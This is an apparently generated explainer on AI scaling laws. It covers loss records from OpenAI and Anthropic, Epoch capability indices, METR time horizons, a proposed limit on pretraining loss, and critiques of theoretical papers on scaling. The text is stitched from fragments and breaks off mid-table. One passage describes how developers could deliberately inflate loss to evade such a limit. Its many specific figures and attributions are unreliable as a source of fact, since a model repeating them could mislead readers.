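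*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three decades and notes that it also occurs in linear models and in random forests, which combine many decision trees. It has not been a problem for scaling laws in language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that the peak generally does not appear in studies such as those of Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues, possibly because developers stop training before a model fits its data exactly. Chinchilla, trained on twenty tokens per parameter with little repetition, was far from an exact fit. The peak could become relevant if developers ran short of new text and trained very large models on the same text many times.

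## Progress across successive frontier models

Almost all the scaling laws described so far were fitted to networks that share a recipe. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, change the recipe with every generation, so a law fitted to one generation may predict the next poorly.

### The same size with a newer recipe

Meta has released several generations of its Llama models in the same sizes, so we can hold the number of parameters fixed and see what else changes. The table gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026:

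| | Released | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 98.4 | 113.6 | |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 116.3 | 122.6 | |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 115.4 | 125.5 | 129.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | | 127.4 | |

Within each generation, larger models score higher. In the Llama 3.1 generation, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters seems to shrink as models grow, from 10.8 points between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to 4.6 points between 70 billion and 405 billion. The estimates for single models are uncertain by several points, so the evidence for this slowdown is only suggestive.

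The gains at a fixed size are just as large. Models with 70 billion parameters improved by almost 14 points in 17 months. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher than Llama 2 with 70 billion, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. Part of the improvement came from training on more text, which takes more compute at any given size.

Compute also predicts capability poorly when training recipes change. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They used at most about 2.6 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations two years earlier.

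The Llama results of Ho and colleagues imply that ten times the compute with the same training recipe adds about nine points to the index, so 2.6 times the compute should add about four. But Sonnet 4.6, the lowest-scoring Claude model of 2026 in Epoch AI's September data, is 23 points above Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison is rough because it involves two companies and an index that Epoch AI has since revised, but the gap is far too large for compute to explain.

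### Two companies' records of loss

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 for its base models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The rate given earlier is an average, and the loss fell unevenly. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). GPT-4o and o1 then reached 0.904, and o3 0.902. Most of the fall before 2026 therefore came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876. GPT-5.5, released 14 months later, had about the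 same loss. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732.

Anthropic then published its own record in December. The loss of its released models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, released in autumn 2026, or roughly 0.026 a year. The released models improved about one and a half times as fast in the second period. Anthropic's unreleased models improved faster, from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, but three months are too short to establish a rate.

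Anthropic's lower losses may reflect different test text and a different tokeniser rather than better prediction. OpenAI's test text is private code, so Anthropic must have used something else. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 6 on a passage, but one tokeniser splits it into 8 tokens and the other into 12, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. The tokeniser matters much less when each company's recent progress is compared with its own earlier progress, as long as the company keeps the same one.

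### Why the loss began to fall faster

More compute could explain much of the fall in loss across OpenAI's models, but OpenAI plotted loss against date rather than compute. Raschka has said he would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that excess loss, the part above the irreducible loss, is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.18. If that also held for OpenAI's code, getting from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 5 times as much compute if the irreducible loss were 0.3, and about 35 times as much if it were 0.6. Nobody knows the true value, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that Pachocki himself counts this unknown among the problems with his measure. Either increase in compute seems possible over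 two and a half years, so compute alone might account for the size of the fall.

If compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law predicts that the loss will fall more slowly over time. OpenAI's loss fell faster, which makes the timing harder to explain.

A backlog of unused pretraining research would fit the timing better. Mowshowitz concludes from the record that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI had already reached a lower loss with a larger model, GPT-4.5, yet o3 and GPT-5.2 had higher losses than GPT-4.5. If researchers keep finding ways to improve pretraining while the company keeps using older or cheaper base models, the improvements appear all at once when it builds a new one. The record would then understate research progress during the flat years.

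AI systems may also have sped up the research. Kaplan expects AI research to become so productive that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run. But Anthropic's researchers also had strong AI tools, and the loss of the company's released models fell only about one and a half times as fast as before. AI assistance is therefore unlikely to explain most of a sevenfold change at one company.

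Finally, the change could be a measurement artefact. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokeniser with about twice the vocabulary, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the switch to longer tokens would have hidden some of the improvement in 2024 and made the early years look too flat, but it would not produce a break in 2026.

Another objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Ivanov checked this on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He measured their losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of test data made little difference to his results. However, OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small.

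The speed-up is probably real, because Anthropic's record, which used different text and a different tokeniser, also shows a faster fall. The factor of seven is less certain, because it compares nine months of steep decline with more than three years of unusually little change.

### Whether loss can stand in for capability

Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. The proposal assumes that loss tracks capability across models with different recipes. Kaplan's reply included scores for many models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The table combines them with the published losses, which are comparable only within each company:

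| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
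| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points at almost the same loss, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. As Kaplan points out, a limit on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the higher-scoring o3.

The relation is much closer among the Claude models of 2026. Their scores rose by 16 points as their loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225. The only exception in the table is the unreleased August model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Loss may therefore be a useful guide within one company over a few months, when post-training methods change little. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

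Ivanov tried to measure how quickly models improve at a fixed loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He then fitted a formula of this kind:

index score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain for models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so about half of that pace (52%, range 35% to 75%) would have continued even if base-model loss had stopped falling. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

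Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed developers to put all their effort into post-training. His figure also leaves out the gain from reasoning models, the largest known at a fixed loss, because his sample contained only reasoning models.

A limit would also give developers a reason to make the measure less accurate. Kaplan lists several ways to raise a base model's loss without weakening the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. A company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for low pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues add that some cases would be hard to judge. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which might raise its ordinary loss.

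It is also hard to know which abilities a given loss will bring. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.032 above the upper end of that range. At the rate of improvement since February 2026, the company would reach the range in two and a half months, but at the earlier rate it would take almost a year and a half. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

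### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI computes the index from results on 41 benchmarks, without using a model's loss or size. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The method relates scores to capability through the formula given earlier, σ(α(C − D)). A model scores 50% when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

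Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second. The second must then be 10 points harder. If model Y is tested only on the second and scores 73%, it must be 10 points more capable than X and should score 88% on the first. With real data, no set of values fits every score, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a range for each. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about a model's capability.

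The benchmarks' slopes differ greatly. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, but a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the leading models would need two and a half years to make that improvement on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI. Scores can therefore rise suddenly on one benchmark and slowly on another while the index rises steadily.

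The method assumes that one number can represent a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues call over-simplified.

### Trends in the index

From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year. Epoch AI's estimates of 8 and 15 points, mentioned earlier, differ because they split the record by date instead of by type of model. Someone who extended the non-reasoning trend in February 2025 would have expected a score of about 144 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the best model that month, scored 162.

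Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They did this for four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and an index based on WeirdML.

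On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data how fast progress will be. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the two-line method, because there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

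A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best, so Epoch AI found no acceleration on that test. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use other tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data on WeirdML, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The faster trend may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check.

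The newest results are above the trend. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, predicts 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. The record is six points above the line and almost at the top of the range. If the trend had continued, a score that high would occur about one time in twenty.

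This could be the start of another acceleration, but a single record is not yet enough to show that. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. Even if the acceleration is real, it is much smaller than the one in loss. From a best score of 156 in early February, the leading models gained at a rate of about 23 points a year until November, 1.7 times the trend. 机器之心 reports that METR also found that the index had sped up less than OpenAI's loss.

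### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon has the advantage of a familiar unit, the time a human expert needs to do a task. METR first estimates this time for each of its tasks, most of which involve software. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. For example, a model that succeeded on 88% of fifteen-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks would have a horizon of one hour. This does not mean that the model can work for only an hour or that it takes an hour to do a one-hour task.

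METR's first data, published in March 2025, showed that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks and found a similar doubling time of 196 days. At that pace, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast based on this trend. In January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and she put the chance of more than 40 hours at one in five. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

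Cotra concluded that her forecast had been too low. However, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. The true horizon might have barely changed, although the two estimates, taken literally, imply a doubling in about two months. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they test are getting harder to measure.

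The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. Plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because if experts really need twice as long for every task, all the horizons double and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grew with task length, however, would distort the growth rate. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest experts, it would underestimate both how long those tasks take and how fast the horizons are growing.

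Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the smooth doubling in METR's graph came from the 2-to-30-minute range, where longer tasks were barely harder.

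### Scaling reinforcement learning

Both the index and the time horizon include gains from reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of the steps adds the same number of points.

A score that cannot exceed 100% can't climb like this forever. An S-shaped curve is a more realistic choice:

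score = A / (1 + (K / R)^b)

R is the amount of reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, K is the amount at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and b sets how steep the rise is. Plotted against the logarithm of R, the middle of this curve is almost straight. Measurements from early in training may thus fit two curves with very different ceilings, as in this invented example:

| Steps | Ceiling of 60 (K = 1,000, b = 0.70) | Ceiling of 90 (K = 3,157, b = 0.603) |
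|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 18 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 58 | 80 |

A developer who stops at 1,000 steps can't tell the two cases apart, even though a hundred times more training would bring 28 points in one and 50 in the other. Early results also would not easily show whether a new recipe raises the ceiling or only reduces the number of steps needed to approach it.

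Reinforcement learning may also have caused a burst of progress that developers cannot repeat. If they raise its share of a fixed compute budget from 1% to 50%, they multiply the compute spent on it by fifty. After that, they can at most double that compute unless the whole budget grows. The faster trend since 2024 could therefore slow, even if extra reinforcement learning compute remained as useful as the curve predicts.

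### Why a steady trend over time is not a law about size

When capability rises in a straight line over time, the trend combines the effects of more compute and better methods, and developers decide how much of each to add. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two effects and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

Their results, given earlier, can be used to divide the yearly gain of about 0.55 units roughly between more efficient methods and more training compute. If tenfold compute adds about 0.39 units, a sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency is worth about 0.30 units. The remaining 0.25 would come from training compute that grows a little more than fourfold each year. If developers stopped increasing compute and their methods kept improving at the same rate, capability would rise by 0.30 units a year. If they only doubled compute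 each year, it would rise by 0.42. The relation between compute and capability is the same in every case, but capability rises at a different rate over time.

The sixfold figure covers every kind of improvement in method, including better training text and better network design. To separate those two, researchers could train an old and a new design, each on both old and new text. The new text might cut the compute needed by a factor of three, for example, and the new design by a factor of two. If the two gains are independent, a model with both needs one-sixth of the compute. But the new design may be better mainly because it makes better use of the new text, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

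Extending the calendar trend is still a reasonable way to forecast next year's best model, as long as developers keep spending and inventing at similar rates. But the trend doesn't show how much a developer would gain from a larger model. It would give the same forecast for two models released on the same day, even if one had ten times as many parameters as the other.

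## What a theorem about scaling has to assume

Trends in real models mix the effect of size with everything else that developers change. A theorem could isolate the effect of size by showing what must happen as the number of parameters, N, grows under stated conditions. The strongest argument that capability provably grows in a straight line with size has five premises:

1. The training data follow a stated probability distribution.
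2. The network belongs to a stated class, such as Transformers of a fixed width and any depth.
3. Training finds the parameters that the theorem is about.
4. With those parameters, the loss is a stated function of N.
5. Capability is a stated function of the loss.

Together, these make capability a function of N. Whether that function is linear depends on how loss changes with N and how capability changes with loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, each doubling of N cuts the size term (the extra loss from having finitely many parameters) by 21%. If capability doubles whenever the size term falls by 21%, it grows in proportion to N. If it instead gains a fixed number of points each time, it grows linearly with the logarithm of N. The theorem about loss would be the same in both cases, so it could not establish linear growth in N by itself.

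### Assumptions about data and networks

A mathematician may study any data distribution and any kind of network, so a theorem's assumptions about them are neither true nor false within the theorem. They become empirical claims when someone applies the theorem to a real model.

A common assumption is that every training example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. Real text violates this assumption because sentences in a document depend on one another, the same passage appears on many websites, and people write about different things each year. The violation may be harmless if the theorem's conclusion also holds for dependent examples, but it matters if a more realistic distribution would give a different scaling curve.

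Some theorems also assume the Markov property, meaning that the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. A novel violates this assumption when its last chapter depends on a clue in the first. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) studies data without the Markov property but, as the title indicates, assumes that training has succeeded.

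The assumption about the network is easier to check because developers know their own designs. For example, it fails if the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and the real model has eighty.

### Whether training finds good parameters

The best-known theorems about what neural networks can do are the universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians have been proving since 1989. According to a typical version, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, provided it has enough units.

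Suppose a function has one input, between 0 and 1, and its slope never exceeds 1. A network with ten simple units can approximate it with ten joined straight lines that meet the function at evenly spaced points and are never more than 0.05 away from it. With ten inputs, a grid with the same spacing has 11¹⁰ points, or about 26 billion. Such theorems guarantee that good parameters exist, but the network may therefore have to be enormous.

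They also don't show that training will find those parameters. Suppose a network with one unit outputs wx + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and is trained to copy inputs between 0 and 1. Setting w = 1 and b = 0 would do this perfectly. But if training starts at w = −1 and b = −1, the output is 0 for every input in that range, and small changes to w or b leave it at 0. Training adjusts parameters according to the effect of small changes, so w and b stay at their starting values.

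*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a less artificial example, the planted clique problem. The task is to find a group of people who all know one another, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances. For a natural measure of error, the better guesses form separate clusters with much worse guesses between them. A search from a random starting point usually begins in a cluster that doesn't contain the hidden group. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, cannot leave that cluster because it doesn't make moves that increase the error. But Maleki and colleagues add that a modified measure of error removes the obstacle in easier versions of the problem. A proof that one training method fails therefore doesn't show that all methods fail.

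Mathematicians can prove that training succeeds for some networks, as in the proofs mentioned earlier for networks with far more parameters than training examples. Zhao cautions that such a proof may explain why a very wide network converges without explaining how networks learn useful features. For a large language model, the claim that training succeeds is still empirical. If a second run with the same model size and data reached a clearly lower loss, it would show that the first had not found the best parameters. In the addition experiments described earlier, identical small models often ended up with very different abilities, so a theorem about the best possible parameters would not have described most of them.

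### Bounds, rates and limits

Mathematics can settle one part of the argument, how loss depends on N, given assumptions about the data, network and training. But most theorems give a bound rather than a formula for the loss. An upper bound is a level the excess loss cannot exceed, and a lower bound is a level it cannot fall below. Proving an exact rate requires both bounds, with the same exponent.

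Suppose someone proves that excess loss is at most 1,000/√N. Both of these invented networks satisfy the bound:

| Parameters | Upper bound | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 10 billion | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Network B gets worse when it grows from 1 million to 100 million parameters, so an upper bound alone doesn't prove that a larger model is better. Adding a lower bound of 100/√N on excess loss would rule out network B and require excess loss to fall at least tenfold between 1 million and 10 billion parameters.

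Theorists often prove only that the loss is at most an unspecified constant times 1/√N. Such a result gives no number for any particular model. A theorem about a limit can be even less informative. If a network's excess loss stayed at 0.5 up to 10³⁰ parameters and then vanished, it would still approach zero as N goes to infinity.

If a real model's measured loss exceeds a correctly proved bound, the theorem is still valid, but at least one of its assumptions must be false for that model.

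### From loss to capability

In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki calls progress on compression the main way surprising new capabilities emerge. This is a reason to expect a link between loss and capability, but the claim is empirical and doesn't specify the function the argument needs.

No such function can hold for every possible model, because Ivanov's model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss however capable it is. Standard language models give every token some probability, so their loss is finite, but a milder version of the problem is possible. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a z, and a developer alters GPT-5.5 to multiply the probability of those tokens by e⁻¹⁰⁰. This adds 100 to the loss on each of them and 0.1 to the average loss. GPT-5.5's loss on OpenAI's test would rise from about 0.88 to 0.98, almost as high as GPT-3.5's, but the model would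 lose very little ability.

These examples don't show whether loss predicts capability in models that nobody has altered to raise the loss. Stronger evidence against this link comes from real models such as GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss but very different capability scores. Mowshowitz estimates that pretraining loss misses "at least half the picture".

Mathematics does provide a weaker link between a model's loss and its predictions. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the standard proof that cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model predicts each possible next word with its true probability. The loss therefore determines all of a model's predictions at the minimum, but models with the same higher loss can differ greatly. For example, one might misjudge adjectives in restaurant reviews and another the digits in sums.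 The paper adds that real training cannot be expected to reach the minimum, because the data, the network and the training method are limited.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, shows that a model's probability for any outcome differs from the true probability, on average, by at most the square root of half the model's excess loss (its loss above the minimum). An excess loss of 0.02 per token gives a limit of 0.1 for a single token. Over a 50-token answer, the excess loss adds up to 1 and the limit rises to 0.71. At 100 tokens the limit is 1, which is no restriction because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Even a tight limit would only show that the model imitates its training text well. If the people who wrote that text usually got a question wrong, a perfect imitator would too.

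### The Limit Theory paper

In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) try to derive both scaling laws and emergent abilities from a few assumptions about networks. They define performance as some function g of a network's excess loss, and say a model displays "emergent intelligence" if its performance approaches a limit as parameters, data and training steps all go to infinity. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of emergence. A model that scored 25% on a four-option test at every size would qualify, because its performance has a limit of 25%.

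Their main quantitative result is Theorem 10. With D for the number of training examples and K for the number of training steps, it is:

|performance − limiting performance| ≲ 1/√N + 1/√D + βᴷ

The symbol ≲ means "at most some constant times", and β is a number below 1. The exponents for model size and data are both 1/2. The result concerns how closely performance approaches a limit, so it does not support the idea that capability grows linearly forever.

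Shu and colleagues assume that the data are independent examples from a fixed distribution and that the loss has a maximum value. Cross-entropy has no maximum, as the letter-Z model shows. Their proof of the data term also assumes that a perfect network would have zero loss, which is impossible for real text. They give a second version without this assumption, but it has an extra term that they say is typically assumed to be small.

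The theorem treats the network as a stack of blocks, each of which transforms the output of the previous one. It requires that, beyond some layer, no block has a "Lip number" above 1. This number measures how much a block stretches the distance between two inputs, per application, when it is applied repeatedly. If each application stretched distances by a factor of 1.1, a hundred would stretch them almost 14,000-fold, and a very deep network would be unstable. Successive blocks must also approach a common operation quickly enough that their differences from it add up to a finite total.

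The theorem assumes that networks grow only in depth, but developers increase both depth and width. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.5 times as many layers (80 instead of 32). If the constants stayed the same, the extra layers would lower the bound by 37%, while the formula 1/√N implies a 66% reduction.

The assumption about training is the least realistic. The term βᴷ requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters with a single lowest point. But swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. If the two units differ in the best network, swapping them gives a different set of parameters with the same loss, so the lowest point is not unique and the loss cannot be strongly convex.

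The paper also cites an estimate, for a simpler kind of network, in which β gets extremely close to 1 as the network grows. Ignoring unknown constants, a network with 100 parameters trained on 1,000 examples would need about 10³⁶ steps to reduce the training error to roughly a third. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that convergence becomes extremely slow and that better estimates are needed.

Finally, the theory allows g to jump, so that performance can improve suddenly. But the proofs of the terms for size and data assume that a small change in loss causes at most a proportionally small change in performance. The proved rates therefore do not apply when performance jumps, which the theory is partly meant to explain.

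### Where the exponent of one half comes from

The proof of the size term follows the network's internal representation from layer to layer as it approaches a final state:

1. Each layer reduces the squared distance to the final state by at least γ times the square of the step it takes, where γ is a positive constant.
2. The squares of all the steps therefore add up to a limited total, however many layers there are.
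3. If steps never get longer, the last of L steps is at most proportional to 1/√L.
4. By assumption, the remaining distance is at most C times the length of the step, where C is another constant, so it is also at most proportional to 1/√L.
5. With fixed width, N is proportional to L, which gives 1/√N.

These assumptions actually imply a much faster approach. Combining the first and fourth points directly shows that each layer multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − γ/C². The reductions compound, so the distance shrinks exponentially with depth. If γ = 0.5, C = 5 and the initial distance is 1, the two arguments give these limits on the remaining distance:

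| Layers | Limit from the published proof | Limit from compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 800 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |

The exponent of 1/2 thus comes from the method of proof. It is a valid upper bound under the assumptions, but not the rate at which such networks would improve.

Shu and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the measurements of Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues. The general form is similar, but the measured exponents are smaller. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, they are about 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. If the measured power law for size continued forever, it would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√N, and at least one assumption would have to be false for real models. Over a finite range, a large enough constant removes the conflict. Here the constant is 17,300:

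| Parameters | Size term in the refitted formula | 17,300/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.90 | 2.07 |
| 16 billion | 0.136 | 0.137 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.017 |

The measured curve stays below the bound throughout the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. It would be above the bound at a trillion parameters, but setting the bound's constant to 33,000 would keep the curve below it there too. The mismatch in exponents therefore doesn't refute any assumption. The evidence against the assumptions comes from facts about networks themselves, such as the existence of equally good twins.

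The unspecified constants also limit the theorem's practical value. Shu and colleagues suggest that it can guide the ratio of data to model size. If the loss really followed a/√N + b/√D, the best ratio of D to N for fixed compute would be (b/a)². That ratio would be twenty tokens per parameter if b were about 4.5 times a, but the theorem doesn't determine a or b.

### What their experiments test

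Shu and colleagues compared two Transformer designs that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, rather than testing the exponents by measuring loss across model sizes. In the design of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, the blocks have an infinite Lip number. In GPT-2's design, the number is at most 1 if certain parts of each block satisfy a further condition. Each test model had a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. The GPT-2-like model averaged 47.6% on 13 benchmarks, and the GPT-1-like model averaged 34.9%.

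Training of the GPT-1-like models collapsed in separate runs with 6 to 96 layers, and the problem grew worse with depth. This is good evidence that the newer design is more stable. But OpenAI trained the original 12-layer GPT-1 successfully, so an infinite Lip number doesn't prevent a finite network from learning.

They also checked whether later blocks become alike in five open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B. They took the internal representation at a chosen depth, fed it separately into every layer and measured how much each layer changed it. Beyond a certain depth, most layers changed it very little, but the last few changed it noticeably. This is consistent with later blocks becoming alike, but it cannot confirm that the differences between blocks have a finite total, because any real network has a finite number of layers and a finite list of numbers always has a finite total.

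### What computer checking secures

Proof checkers such as Lean test whether each inference in a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and they can catch errors that human readers miss. When the blocks of the network differ, the published proof of the size term contains an inference that a checker would reject. To show that the steps never get longer, Shu and colleagues treat each layer's input as if that same layer had produced it, when the previous layer did. The conclusion still holds, because the compounding argument doesn't need this inference.

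A checker would verify only that the bound in the repaired proof follows from the assumptions, not that any real network satisfies them. It would also accept "emergent intelligence" as a name for the existence of a limit, since the name plays no part in the deduction. People still have to compare the formal definitions and assumptions with the models they care about. For the size term, researchers would have to estimate γ and C in networks of increasing depth and see whether the same values still worked.

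## Models of learning in which the power law can be proved

The exponent of one half in the Limit Theory paper came from the method of proof. Other theorists study much simpler learners, for which they can calculate how fast the loss falls, not just an upper bound on it. They hope to explain why the measured curves are power laws.

### Learning the commonest skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give the simplest derivation. They suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, such as continuing a number sequence or opening a quotation after "she said". They call these skills quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. The argument has seven steps:

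1. A network has either learned a skill completely or not at all (assumed).
2. Each prediction depends on one skill. The loss on it is b if the network lacks the skill and a if it has it (assumed).
3. The skill of rank k, counting from the commonest, matters for a share k^(−(α+1))/Z of all predictions, where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1 (assumed).
4. A network learns the n commonest skills (assumed).
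5. Its excess loss is therefore b − a times the share of predictions that need a rarer skill. Adding up the shares beyond rank n gives approximately n^(−α)/(αZ) (proved).
6. Every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so n is proportional to N (assumed).
7. Excess loss is therefore proportional to N^(−α) (proved from the other steps).

To see this in numbers, let α be 0.35, close to the refitted Chinchilla exponent, which makes Z about 3.46. Suppose each skill takes 10,000 parameters and lowers the loss from 3 to 1 on the predictions that need it:

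| Parameters | Skills learned | Predictions that need an unlearned skill | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
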